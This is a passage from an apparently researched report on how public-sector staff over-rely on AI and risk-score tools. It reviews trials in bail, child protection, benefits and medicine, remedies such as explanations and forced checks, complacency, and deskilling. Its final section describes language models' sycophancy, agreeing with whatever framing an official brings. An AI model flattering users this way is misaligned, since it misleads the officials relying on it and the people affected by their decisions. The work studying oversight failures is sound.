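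Risk scores could also widen racial disparities. In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict defendants' behaviour. Participants who saw a risk score were still less accurate than the score alone, and the score raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were lay people, and their predictions did not affect any real defendants. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences in the preliminary data, though the score may have widened an existing gap between men and women. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites another study in which the racial gap in incarceration grew after courts adopted a score, partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

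Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research from several disciplines and concluded that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child protection

A fault in the tool used by Allegheny County's child welfare hotline let researchers examine whether workers resist wrong scores. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so some workers saw scores that were too high or too low. Researchers later recalculated the scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

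These workers had the caller's information and access to the underlying records, so they could weigh the score against other evidence. But they may not have noticed any mistakes. A worker who ignored the score and judged well from the call would also disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones. Workers' decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived, so at least some of them used it, but others may have given it little weight. Most of the errors were also mild. The analysis treats the recalculated score as correct, but that score doesn't establish whether a child was in danger.

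Two randomised trials tracked what happened to children after officials' decisions. In one, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), child-protection workers had an algorithm's support when deciding where to send investigators. In a sample of 4,681, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency's surveillance of Black children also fell. This is unusually strong evidence that workers decide better with an algorithm than without one, because hospital admissions don't depend on the workers' opinion of who was at risk.

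Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where some supervisors' case records came with a risk score. Access to the score increased services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. Reports are a weaker measure than injuries, because a teacher or neighbour may no longer see a child who has moved into foster care.

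Both results would help an agency decide whether to give its staff a score. They don't show how often workers followed a wrong score, or whether the algorithm would have done better on its own.

### Benefit claims and office work

Generative AI often drafts material for a decision instead of recommending one. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested this use at Colorado's labour department. Officials there decide whether people who left a job qualify for unemployment benefits, and they often have to question the worker or the employer first. The researchers trained small open models to suggest topics and draft the questions. These models could run inside the department's secure system.

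Eight officials worked on past claims, alternating weeks with and without an AI tool, and produced 788 drafts. Quality reviewers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. All eight officials called the tool useful, and half believed it saved time. The measured saving averaged four seconds per draft, which could be due to chance, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for drafts written with AI.

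In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions officials had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred the drafts officials wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These officials may have been more skilled than usual, had more time, or taken more care because they were in a trial. A department that introduced the tool and compared the results with last year's work could have credited the AI with the whole improvement.

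Officials used the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost never discarded it. Reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the model's own, so the officials improved on the AI alone. Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance. However, an official can improve the wording of a draft's questions without noticing that one is missing. The trial also didn't cover the final decision on each claim, so it can't show whether the tool would have caused anyone to lose benefits.

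*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Staff chose either to answer questions about an insurer's report or to analyse a dataset, and the researchers then randomly gave some of them a tool built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Graders didn't know who had used the tool. On the documents task, AI users scored 17% higher and reported finishing in 33 minutes instead of 50. On the data task, they scored 12% lower and saved no significant time.

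That 12% understates the increase in mistakes. Staff without AI scored 36.5 out of 40 and staff with it scored 32.3, so the average marks lost more than doubled, from 3.5 to 7.7. On the documents task, AI users did well when the answer was in one section of the report and worse when they had to gather it from across the report. A caseworker using an AI summary could have similar trouble if the important facts are scattered through a long interview. Newer models would probably do better on both tasks, but this trial can't show whether staff would catch the remaining mistakes.

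A much larger British trial relied mainly on what users said. From September to December 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), a ministerial statement, reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, that 82% would not want to go back to working without Copilot, and that users reported better work. The minister mentioned no comparison group or check for errors. The Department for Business and Trade later published an evaluation of its own Copilot trial, which found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive. Half of Colorado's officials believed in a time saving that the researchers could barely detect, so an agency shouldn't rely on users' estimates alone.

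### What a trial must measure to support a safety claim

Time saved and average quality can show that AI makes officials more productive, but they aren't enough to show that it is safe, because particular harms may increase while average results improve. Suppose officials decide 1,000 benefit requests, wrongly refusing 10 and wrongly approving 90. With an AI, they wrongly refuse 30 and wrongly approve 40. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but three times as many people are refused money they were entitled to.

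Most of the agency studies would miss a change like this, because they did not count the AI's mistakes that staff let through.

| Study | Measured by researchers | Reported by users | AI mistakes that staff let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues | Bail decisions, new crimes, missed court dates | Nothing | Estimated only as differences between groups |
| Allegheny hotline, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Decisions to investigate, recalculated scores | Nothing | Measured for scores affected by the fault |
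| Colorado benefits, Magesh and colleagues | Drafting time, blind comparisons of drafts | Usefulness, time saved | Not measured |
| Irish central bank, Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Blind grades | Time taken | Included in the grades but not counted separately |
| British Copilot trial, UK Parliament | Adoption | Time saved, quality, satisfaction | No measure mentioned |

To count these mistakes, researchers need cases whose correct answers have been established independently. They should also record what the AI would have decided in cases where officials worked without it. This is easy, because the agency can run the tool in the background and hide its output. Researchers can then compare officials alone, the AI alone and officials using the AI on the same kinds of cases.

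The agency also has to decide before the trial how much worse it would let decisions get, because a trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. The rough interval for Dane County includes an increase of five wrong decisions per 100 people. If a court considered an increase of two unacceptable, it would need a larger trial before it could call the score safe.

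A short trial may also miss changes in how people use the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this problem. They divide the full effect of adopting a tool into the immediate effect of first receiving help and the habituation effect of getting used to it. If a tool raises accuracy by four points at first and habituation later lowers it by six, officials end up two points less accurate than if they had never used it, but a one-day trial would show only the four-point gain.

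Randomising by case, as in Dane County, can make these effects hard to see, because judges who decide a case without a score have recently used one in other cases. Wang and Baiocchi would instead give the tool to different officials at different times and later withdraw it from some of them, while other officials have it throughout or never get it. Withdrawing the tool shows whether officials who have grown used to it can still do the job without it.

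## Whether explanations, warnings, training and forced checks reduce over-reliance

If a trial shows that officials let many of an AI's mistakes through, the agency can add explanations to the output, make officials stop and think, warn them, show them the AI's confidence, train them or assign a second reviewer. Most experiments on these remedies count how often people follow wrong advice, but that count can fall simply because people follow less advice of every kind, including correct advice.

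The reviewer described earlier handles 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 40% of the wrong outputs and overturns 2% of the right ones, which leaves 49 errors. A remedy that makes the reviewer more suspicious, but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, might raise the catch rate to 60% and the share of right outputs overturned to 6%. The reviewer would then miss 20 errors and introduce 57, leaving 77. If the catch rate rose to 60% while the share of right outputs overturned stayed at 2%, 39 errors would remain.

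### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to expose an AI's bad reasoning. A doctor who sees that an AI diagnosed pneumonia by looking at the patient's bones should ignore the diagnosis. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 231 clinicians saw only the AI's predictions, while 226 also saw images showing what the AI had based them on.

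McKnight's Senior Living reports that the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. An accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. That difference of about two points could be due to chance, according to Healthcare Dive. Based on the figures without explanations, an AI that is biased for more than about one patient in five would lower clinicians' overall accuracy.

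The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some explanations clearly showed the biased AI focusing on low bone density in patients over 80, which has no bearing on the diagnosis. But learning that the AI focused on something irrelevant doesn't tell a clinician what is wrong with the patient. The clinicians deferred to the AI even though they weren't under ordinary time pressure. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on nuclear regulation, notes that an editorial on the study drew attention to this lack of time pressure.

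Explanations add little to accuracy even when the AI is mostly right. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations produced no significant further gain, though it did raise trust and confidence. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

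*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave explanations a better chance to help. Most earlier experiments had used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants, so people could do well by agreeing with it. This study used questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered law school admission questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence in each answer, and some also saw an explanation.

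On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were 89% accurate, and those who also saw the words behind its answer were 88% accurate. Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. They raised accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and law questions when the AI was wrong. They did not lower it on the book reviews, possibly because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help. Even explanations written by a human expert did not significantly raise overall accuracy.

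*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people will check an explanation if checking takes much less work than doing the task themselves. For example, tracing a route drawn through a large maze to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than finding the route. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes the supporting research, in which 731 people solved mazes. Checking a highlighted X-ray doesn't save as much work, because the clinician still has to make the diagnosis.

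A fairly practical rule for agencies is to show evidence that a reviewer can check quickly. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the underlying documents in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information. When the AI also supplied a written explanation, they used the documents less often, though they returned to them if the explanation seemed flawed. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

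An asylum summary could therefore show the relevant interview passage beside each statement. That would make a wrong date easy to catch and would probably help readers tell correct statements from incorrect ones. It would not help them notice a fact the summary omits, because there would be no statement to check.

### Forced checks

A forced check interrupts people while they are deciding. Clinicians have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such checks, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

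Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others faced one of three forced checks. They had to choose first and could then revise their choice, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. Results did not differ significantly between the three checks, so the table combines them.

| Result | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced check |
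|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced checks clearly reduced over-reliance, but on meals the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. Participants got better at telling good advice from bad (their sensitivity, as defined in signal detection theory, rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5), but they also became more willing to reject advice in general.

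Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Participants gained 19 points on the meals where it was wrong and lost about 5 on the meals where it was right. If both effects stayed the same with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, forced checks would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. People would probably adapt to a better AI, so the real loss might be smaller. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that a check which helps with a poor model will help with a good one.

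Buçinca and colleagues also found that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average differences were modest. On a five-point scale, participants rated the complexity of forced checks at 2.95, compared with 2.64 for simple explanations. Their willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 for forced checks and 3.78 for simple explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Office staff who face the same interruption every day may be less patient than the participants. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. A 30-second wait also adds more than eight hours to 1,000 cases.

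The benefit may not reach the staff who most need it. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% at finding the best replacement ingredient. For the others, the change from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups improved at spotting which ingredient to remove.

Deciding before seeing the advice has other drawbacks. Romeo and Conti describe research on radiologists and cardiologists in which showing the AI's answer first improved diagnostic accuracy but made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who gave their own diagnosis first sometimes clung to it when the AI disagreed, and sometimes came to trust the AI too much in later cases after it agreed.

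### Warnings

Warnings are easy to add and might prompt people to look at evidence they would otherwise skip. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested them in three experiments using an invented disease. Participants classified tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI gave advice on 60 samples, and its advice was always wrong for the ten that had one particular mixture of cells. The samples were simple enough that anyone who looked carefully could usually see the right answer.

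In the first experiment, 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. These groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively, of the samples on which the AI was wrong. Only the first and third groups differed significantly, and only in the second half of the assisted work. The result supports telling people the error rate, but it doesn't establish that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

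The second experiment used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 people recruited online, those who saw the warning misclassified about 17% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with 30% for those who did not. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people, and the benefit almost disappeared. Warned participants misclassified 32% and unwarned participants 35%. A group that worked without AI misclassified 4%. When the second and third experiments are pooled, the rates are about 24% with the warning and 32% without it.

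Vicente and Matute also switched the AI off to see whether people would keep making its mistake. In the third experiment, error rates on the same mixture were then 15% for people who had seen the warning, 24% for those who hadn't and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning also reduced errors in later decisions made without the AI, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group that never had it. This is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other either.

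The warnings in the first experiment did not make people noticeably worse on samples where the AI was right, so they seem to have helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. This may depend on the task being easy, since people could see the answer once a warning made them look at a sample. A caseworker who looks again at an ambiguous file may only become more doubtful.

Knowing the error rate didn't keep people from over-relying on the AI either. In the third experiment, most participants in both AI groups said they had noticed mistakes, and these participants estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They needed to know which recommendations were wrong, which they can't learn from a general warning.

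### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence figure can give the reviewer some of that information. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI made eight errors in each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them fell in the half where it was less confident, so reviewers could look for mistakes mainly in that half. The AI's raw confidence scores matched its accuracy poorly, so Bansal and colleagues first corrected them using other cases with known answers. An agency would need to do the same with its own cases, and again whenever it changes the model.

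Suppose 200 of an AI's 1,000 outputs have low confidence and contain 40 of its 50 errors. If the reviewer who catches 40% of wrong outputs and overturns 2% of right ones reviews only those 200, they catch 16 errors and introduce about 3, leaving 37. Reviewing everything leaves 49, because reviewing the other 800 outputs catches 4 errors and introduces about 16.

The gain comes from choosing which cases people review, and it would shrink if the AI were unsure about the same cases that people find hard. Reviewing only some cases also means that nobody catches the ten errors the AI made confidently. An agency could accept such errors in minor payments, but hardly in the selection of missile targets.

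There is less evidence that simply showing people the AI's confidence as a number changes how they decide. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than people who saw only an explanation. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, everyone with AI help saw its confidence, so we can't tell how much the number contributed to their good results.

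Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but those who rejected its answer still had to find the right one, and final accuracy did not improve significantly.

Words can have a similar effect. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied less on an AI that began uncertain answers with "I'm not sure, but". The phrase is easy to notice but harder than a percentage to compare with the AI's actual record. Its value depends on the AI using it selectively. If it appears on every answer, it becomes a general warning, and if it appears on reliable answers, it may lead people to reject good advice.

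### Training

Skitka's experiment with single students and pairs, described earlier, also compared three kinds of training. The group told that they could check the automated aid's instructions against the gauges and map followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong instructions. The group told that they must check followed 3.31, and a third group, also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.59.

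Teaching students about the errors cut the share of wrong instructions they followed from 64% to 43%, but didn't change how often they missed events that the aid failed to flag. Adding "Verify" to each on-screen instruction made no difference to either error, perhaps because it appeared on right and wrong instructions alike. The experiment measured only these two errors, so it can't show whether the trained students also ignored more correct instructions. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but their training wasn't randomly assigned.

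Stein, drawing on earlier research, reports that aviation training reduces automation bias more when instructors deliberately expose operators to failures than when they only warn that failures happen, though exposure doesn't eliminate the bias. Practice could help people distinguish failures from correct output by showing them what a failure looks like, which a lecture can't easily do.

Too much practice with failures might put people off using the tool. In a study of 116 people that Romeo and Conti describe, those who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do, while those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's mistakes out of the first ten samples to avoid a bad first impression. An agency could mix failures with correct outputs in its exercises and tell trainees which errors they missed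 and which correct outputs they rejected.

Training in the underlying task may reduce over-reliance more than training about AI. Someone who understands loans, wounds or asylum law can judge an AI's output independently. Romeo and Conti review another study, in which 210 nurses and doctors assessed wounds. Those trained specifically in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong AI advice.

Expertise only partly protects people from over-reliance. When a simulated AI gave 27 radiologists wrong scores for mammograms, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experienced group had presumably spent years acquiring that protection. A government department that recruits new caseworkers every few months can't give them the same protection with a short course.

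### Accountability and a second reviewer

Evidence is mixed on whether holding reviewers accountable for mistakes makes them check more carefully. Stein cites experiments in which feeling personally accountable reduced both omission and commission errors, while compliance with procedures alone did not. Romeo and Conti reach a less favourable conclusion, citing an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. Emphasising the participants' responsibility did not significantly increase checking.

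These findings may be compatible. Telling people that they are responsible doesn't necessarily make them feel responsible, especially when the system makes checking slow. Accountability could also lead people to reject advice to look independent, as the freelancers in Almog's study did when an assessor could see how often they relied on the AI. An agency would do better to review a sample of decisions for accuracy. The review would need to count both the wrong outputs that reviewers accepted and the correct ones they rejected, because reviewers who get into trouble for only one of these mistakes will learn to avoid only that one.

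There is also little evidence that adding a second person helps. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, and Stein warns that each member of a team may assume that someone else has checked. A second reviewer who sees the same AI output can also make the same mistake. It seems more promising to have the second person decide a sample of cases without seeing the output and then compare the results, though this takes nearly as much work as doing those cases by hand.

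### How far the evidence goes

The 35 studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed had 19,774 participants and covered medicine, defence, public administration and other fields. They conclude that explanations make systems more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions, and that agencies and designers should encourage users to actively check outputs. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people who knew the AI could be wrong checked more, and people who checked more thoroughly chose better candidates.

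The conclusion about explanations is well supported, since experiments with clinicians and online participants found similar results. The evidence for more checking is weaker. Careful people may both check more and decide better, so the link between checking and better decisions doesn't prove that making everyone check would help. The most common measure in the 35 studies was agreement with wrong advice, which falls even when a remedy merely makes people distrust the AI. Romeo and Conti also excluded conference papers, including Bansal and colleagues' experiment, although computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences.

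A field trial lasting at least a year could settle much of this. An agency would randomly assign teams of officials to use the tool as usual, to decide before seeing its output, to review mainly low-confidence outputs, or to practise with realistic failures. The agency would plant errors, including missing facts, to measure how many wrong outputs officials accept, and independent experts would check a sample of other cases for correct outputs that officials overturned.

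The trial would compare results from the first and last months, because the effect of any remedy may fade. If 5% of outputs are wrong, reliably telling a 40% catch rate from a 50% one would take almost 8,000 files per group in each of those months. The agency should also record the time spent on each file, because a forced check could make an asylum applicant wait months longer, and the error count won't include that harm.

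## Whether reliance becomes riskier over time and as AI improves

An official who catches 40% of an AI's errors in the first month may catch fewer a year later, even if the software and the workload stay the same. One reason is that checking rarely turns up an error. Suppose the official spends five minutes checking each output, and 5% of outputs are wrong. At a 40% catch rate, the official catches one error for about every four hours of checking. If the supplier improves the tool so that only 0.5% of outputs are wrong, catching one error takes about 42 hours, and an official who skims will usually face no consequences.

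Stein warns that an aid that is right 95% of the time may cause its worst failures after people have learned that checking is usually unnecessary, a pattern Stein calls learned carelessness.

The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Developers hear most about the mistakes that users notice, so fixing those leaves the plausible ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that better language models also produce more convincing output, so people find it harder to tell when a model is wrong. They are responding to people who expect over-reliance to matter less as AI improves. They support their argument with reasoning more than with measurements.

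### Complacency in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people become less watchful when automation's reliability is constant. Forty people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and the researchers measured how well they noticed malfunctions that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

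After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, the difference disappeared, and people detected failures very efficiently with either routine.

This result suggests that people relax when a system behaves predictably and they have other work to do, as they do in most government offices. It doesn't show that people watch a 99% reliable system less closely than a 90% reliable one, because the experiment compared constant reliability with variable reliability. People who only monitored did well, but the sessions lasted about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch a display on which little happens, so they might do worse over longer periods.

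An agency might keep staff alert by planting errors or by exposing staff to realistic failures in training. Making the tool itself worse for this purpose wouldn't be sensible.

### When a better system still does less harm

Even if reviewers become less watchful as a tool improves, fewer errors may get past them. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors and miss 300. A new version makes only 50 errors in the same number of outputs, and reviewers catch 20% of them and miss 40. The number of missed errors has fallen by 87%. If the reviewers had stopped checking, all 50 errors would have got through, which is still 83% fewer than before.

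A small improvement in an AI tool's accuracy can increase the number of errors reviewers miss if they also catch a smaller share of them. If the catch rate halves from 40% to 20%, the tool's error rate has to fall by at least a quarter to keep the number of missed errors from rising. With that drop in the catch rate, an update that cuts the error rate from 5% to 4% would raise the number of missed errors from 300 to 320 per 10,000 cases.

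A large improvement can also increase total harm if the agency responds by using the tool more widely. With ten times as many cases, reviewers in the example would miss 400 errors. Total harm can rise too if the remaining errors are more serious, but each would have to do more than 7.5 times as much harm as before. That seems unlikely for benefit advances but quite possible for a system that identifies aircraft.

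Average results can also hide periods when the system performs much worse. Suppose a change in the law makes the new version wrong in 20% of cases until someone notices. In 10,000 cases, reviewers who still catch 40% of errors would miss 1,200, while reviewers who now catch only 20% would miss 1,600 and probably take longer to notice the problem. An agency that has cut staff because the tool works well will also have fewer people who can take over. Weaker review therefore matters most when the system behaves unusually, and a year of good average results gives little warning of this.

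### Whether people lose the skill to check

Reviewers may miss errors because they have stopped looking or because they no longer know what to look for. The best-known field evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The tool turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

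*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after an AI tool was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

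It is much less certain that the AI caused the fall. The study had no comparison centres without the tool, and patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. A clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal variation, other trends over time and changes in the mix of patients could still explain it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search for growths.

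*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also argues that the study's secondary results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, because the average number of adenomas found per patient did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker because the average still fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the drop in the main result, and the study may have been too small to confirm it. The number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have failed to detect even a large change.

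A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the tool and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better after losing the tool than before they had it.

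Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. A doctor who expects help on most days might search less actively on the others because of reduced attention rather than lost skill, and might recover the habit once the help stops entirely.

A simpler explanation for the Norwegian result, at least among the experienced doctors, may be that they mostly ignored the tool and so didn't come to depend on it. It didn't improve their results while they had it. The trial also had no group that went without AI throughout, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies can't settle whether AI erodes skill. The Polish findings justify looking for the effect, although the Norwegian trial gives some reason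 to doubt that it is large and lasting.

Randomised experiments give stronger causal evidence, but over a much shorter period. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, either with or without help from GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

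Part of that gap came from a design flaw. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, tested everyone's ability before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

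Because participants were randomly assigned, AI access very probably caused the remaining difference, but it is less clear that the difference reflects lost ability. It may owe more to missed practice, since the group without AI had just practised on 11 problems, while many people with AI had asked for the answers. Participants also had no financial reason to try once the help disappeared. The 61% who said they used the AI mainly for direct answers did worst afterwards, solving 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that hints are safer.

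Other experiments have had mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which secondary-school students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did worse without it than students who never had it. A tutor designed to guide them largely prevented the harm. In another trial, programmers with AI learned less about unfamiliar software. A third study detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit. The paper concludes that the recent experiments alone do not establish a lasting loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. However, weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which could explain the difference.

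Most of these experiments tested people who were learning or practising a task, so the results may apply better to new recruits than to experienced officials. A caseworker who has read asylum interviews for ten years could lose that skill, but one who starts with AI summaries may never acquire it. An agency with high turnover could therefore lose its ability to check summaries within a few years, even if no individual caseworker became less skilled.

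### Slow review in nuclear regulation

Most research on automation bias concerns decisions that people make in seconds or minutes, but nuclear regulators may spend months on a technical review and years on a licence. Stein examines what could go wrong if AI systems summarise the evidence in such reviews, check it against requirements or flag anomalies.

In slow work, reviewers have time to look at the evidence, several people usually examine the same submission, and staff have to justify their conclusions in writing. How well these protections work depends on how people use the AI. Time helps only if reviewers spend some of it reasoning independently. A second reviewer adds little after reading the same AI summary as the first, and a written justification that repeats the AI's reasoning would look complete in an audit even if nobody had tested that reasoning.

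Stein identifies four risks that build up slowly. The first is habituation, in which reviewers come to treat the absence of an AI warning as evidence that no problem exists. Reviewers may also leave the reading to the AI, because a submission can be too large for anyone to absorb and a tool meant to check all of it is hard to refuse. If the AI does the routine checks for long enough, the organisation may lose people who can do them by hand. Finally, each reviewer may assume that someone else has checked.

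There is very little direct evidence for these risks in nuclear review. Regulators have made little large-scale use of AI for this work, and Stein describes the analysis as anticipatory. It draws on evidence from aviation, medicine and laboratory experiments. The warning about shared responsibility, for example, is based on Skitka's work on teams, but licensing engineers with professional reputations at stake may behave differently. The analysis is best read as a set of predictions, which a regulator could test by assessing its reviewers before introducing a tool and at intervals afterwards.

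One warning sign Stein proposes is a fall in how often reviewers change the AI's findings. This might mean that reviewers have become complacent, but it would also happen if the AI had improved. Stein also suggests inserting errors without telling reviewers, which can help distinguish between these explanations as long as the errors remain equally difficult to spot.

### What language models and agents add

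A fraud score is a single number that an official can accept or reject, but a language model may produce three pages in which nearly everything is right. If an asylum summary contains 40 statements and one is false, a caseworker who accepts the summary has relied correctly on 39 statements and wrongly on one. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures of reliance fail for this kind of output because they assume a single piece of advice that is either right or wrong. Fluent prose also makes checking feel less necessary, since a false statement may be as well written and as confidently worded as the true ones around it.

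Language models also tend to agree with the people who use them, which researchers call sycophancy. If an official asks whether an applicant's account seems inconsistent, the model may list inconsistencies, but if the official asks whether the same account seems credible, it may give reasons to believe it. The answer looks like a second opinion but partly repeats the official's own. Most of the experiments described earlier would miss this effect because they used simulated advisors with fixed answers, which can't produce it.

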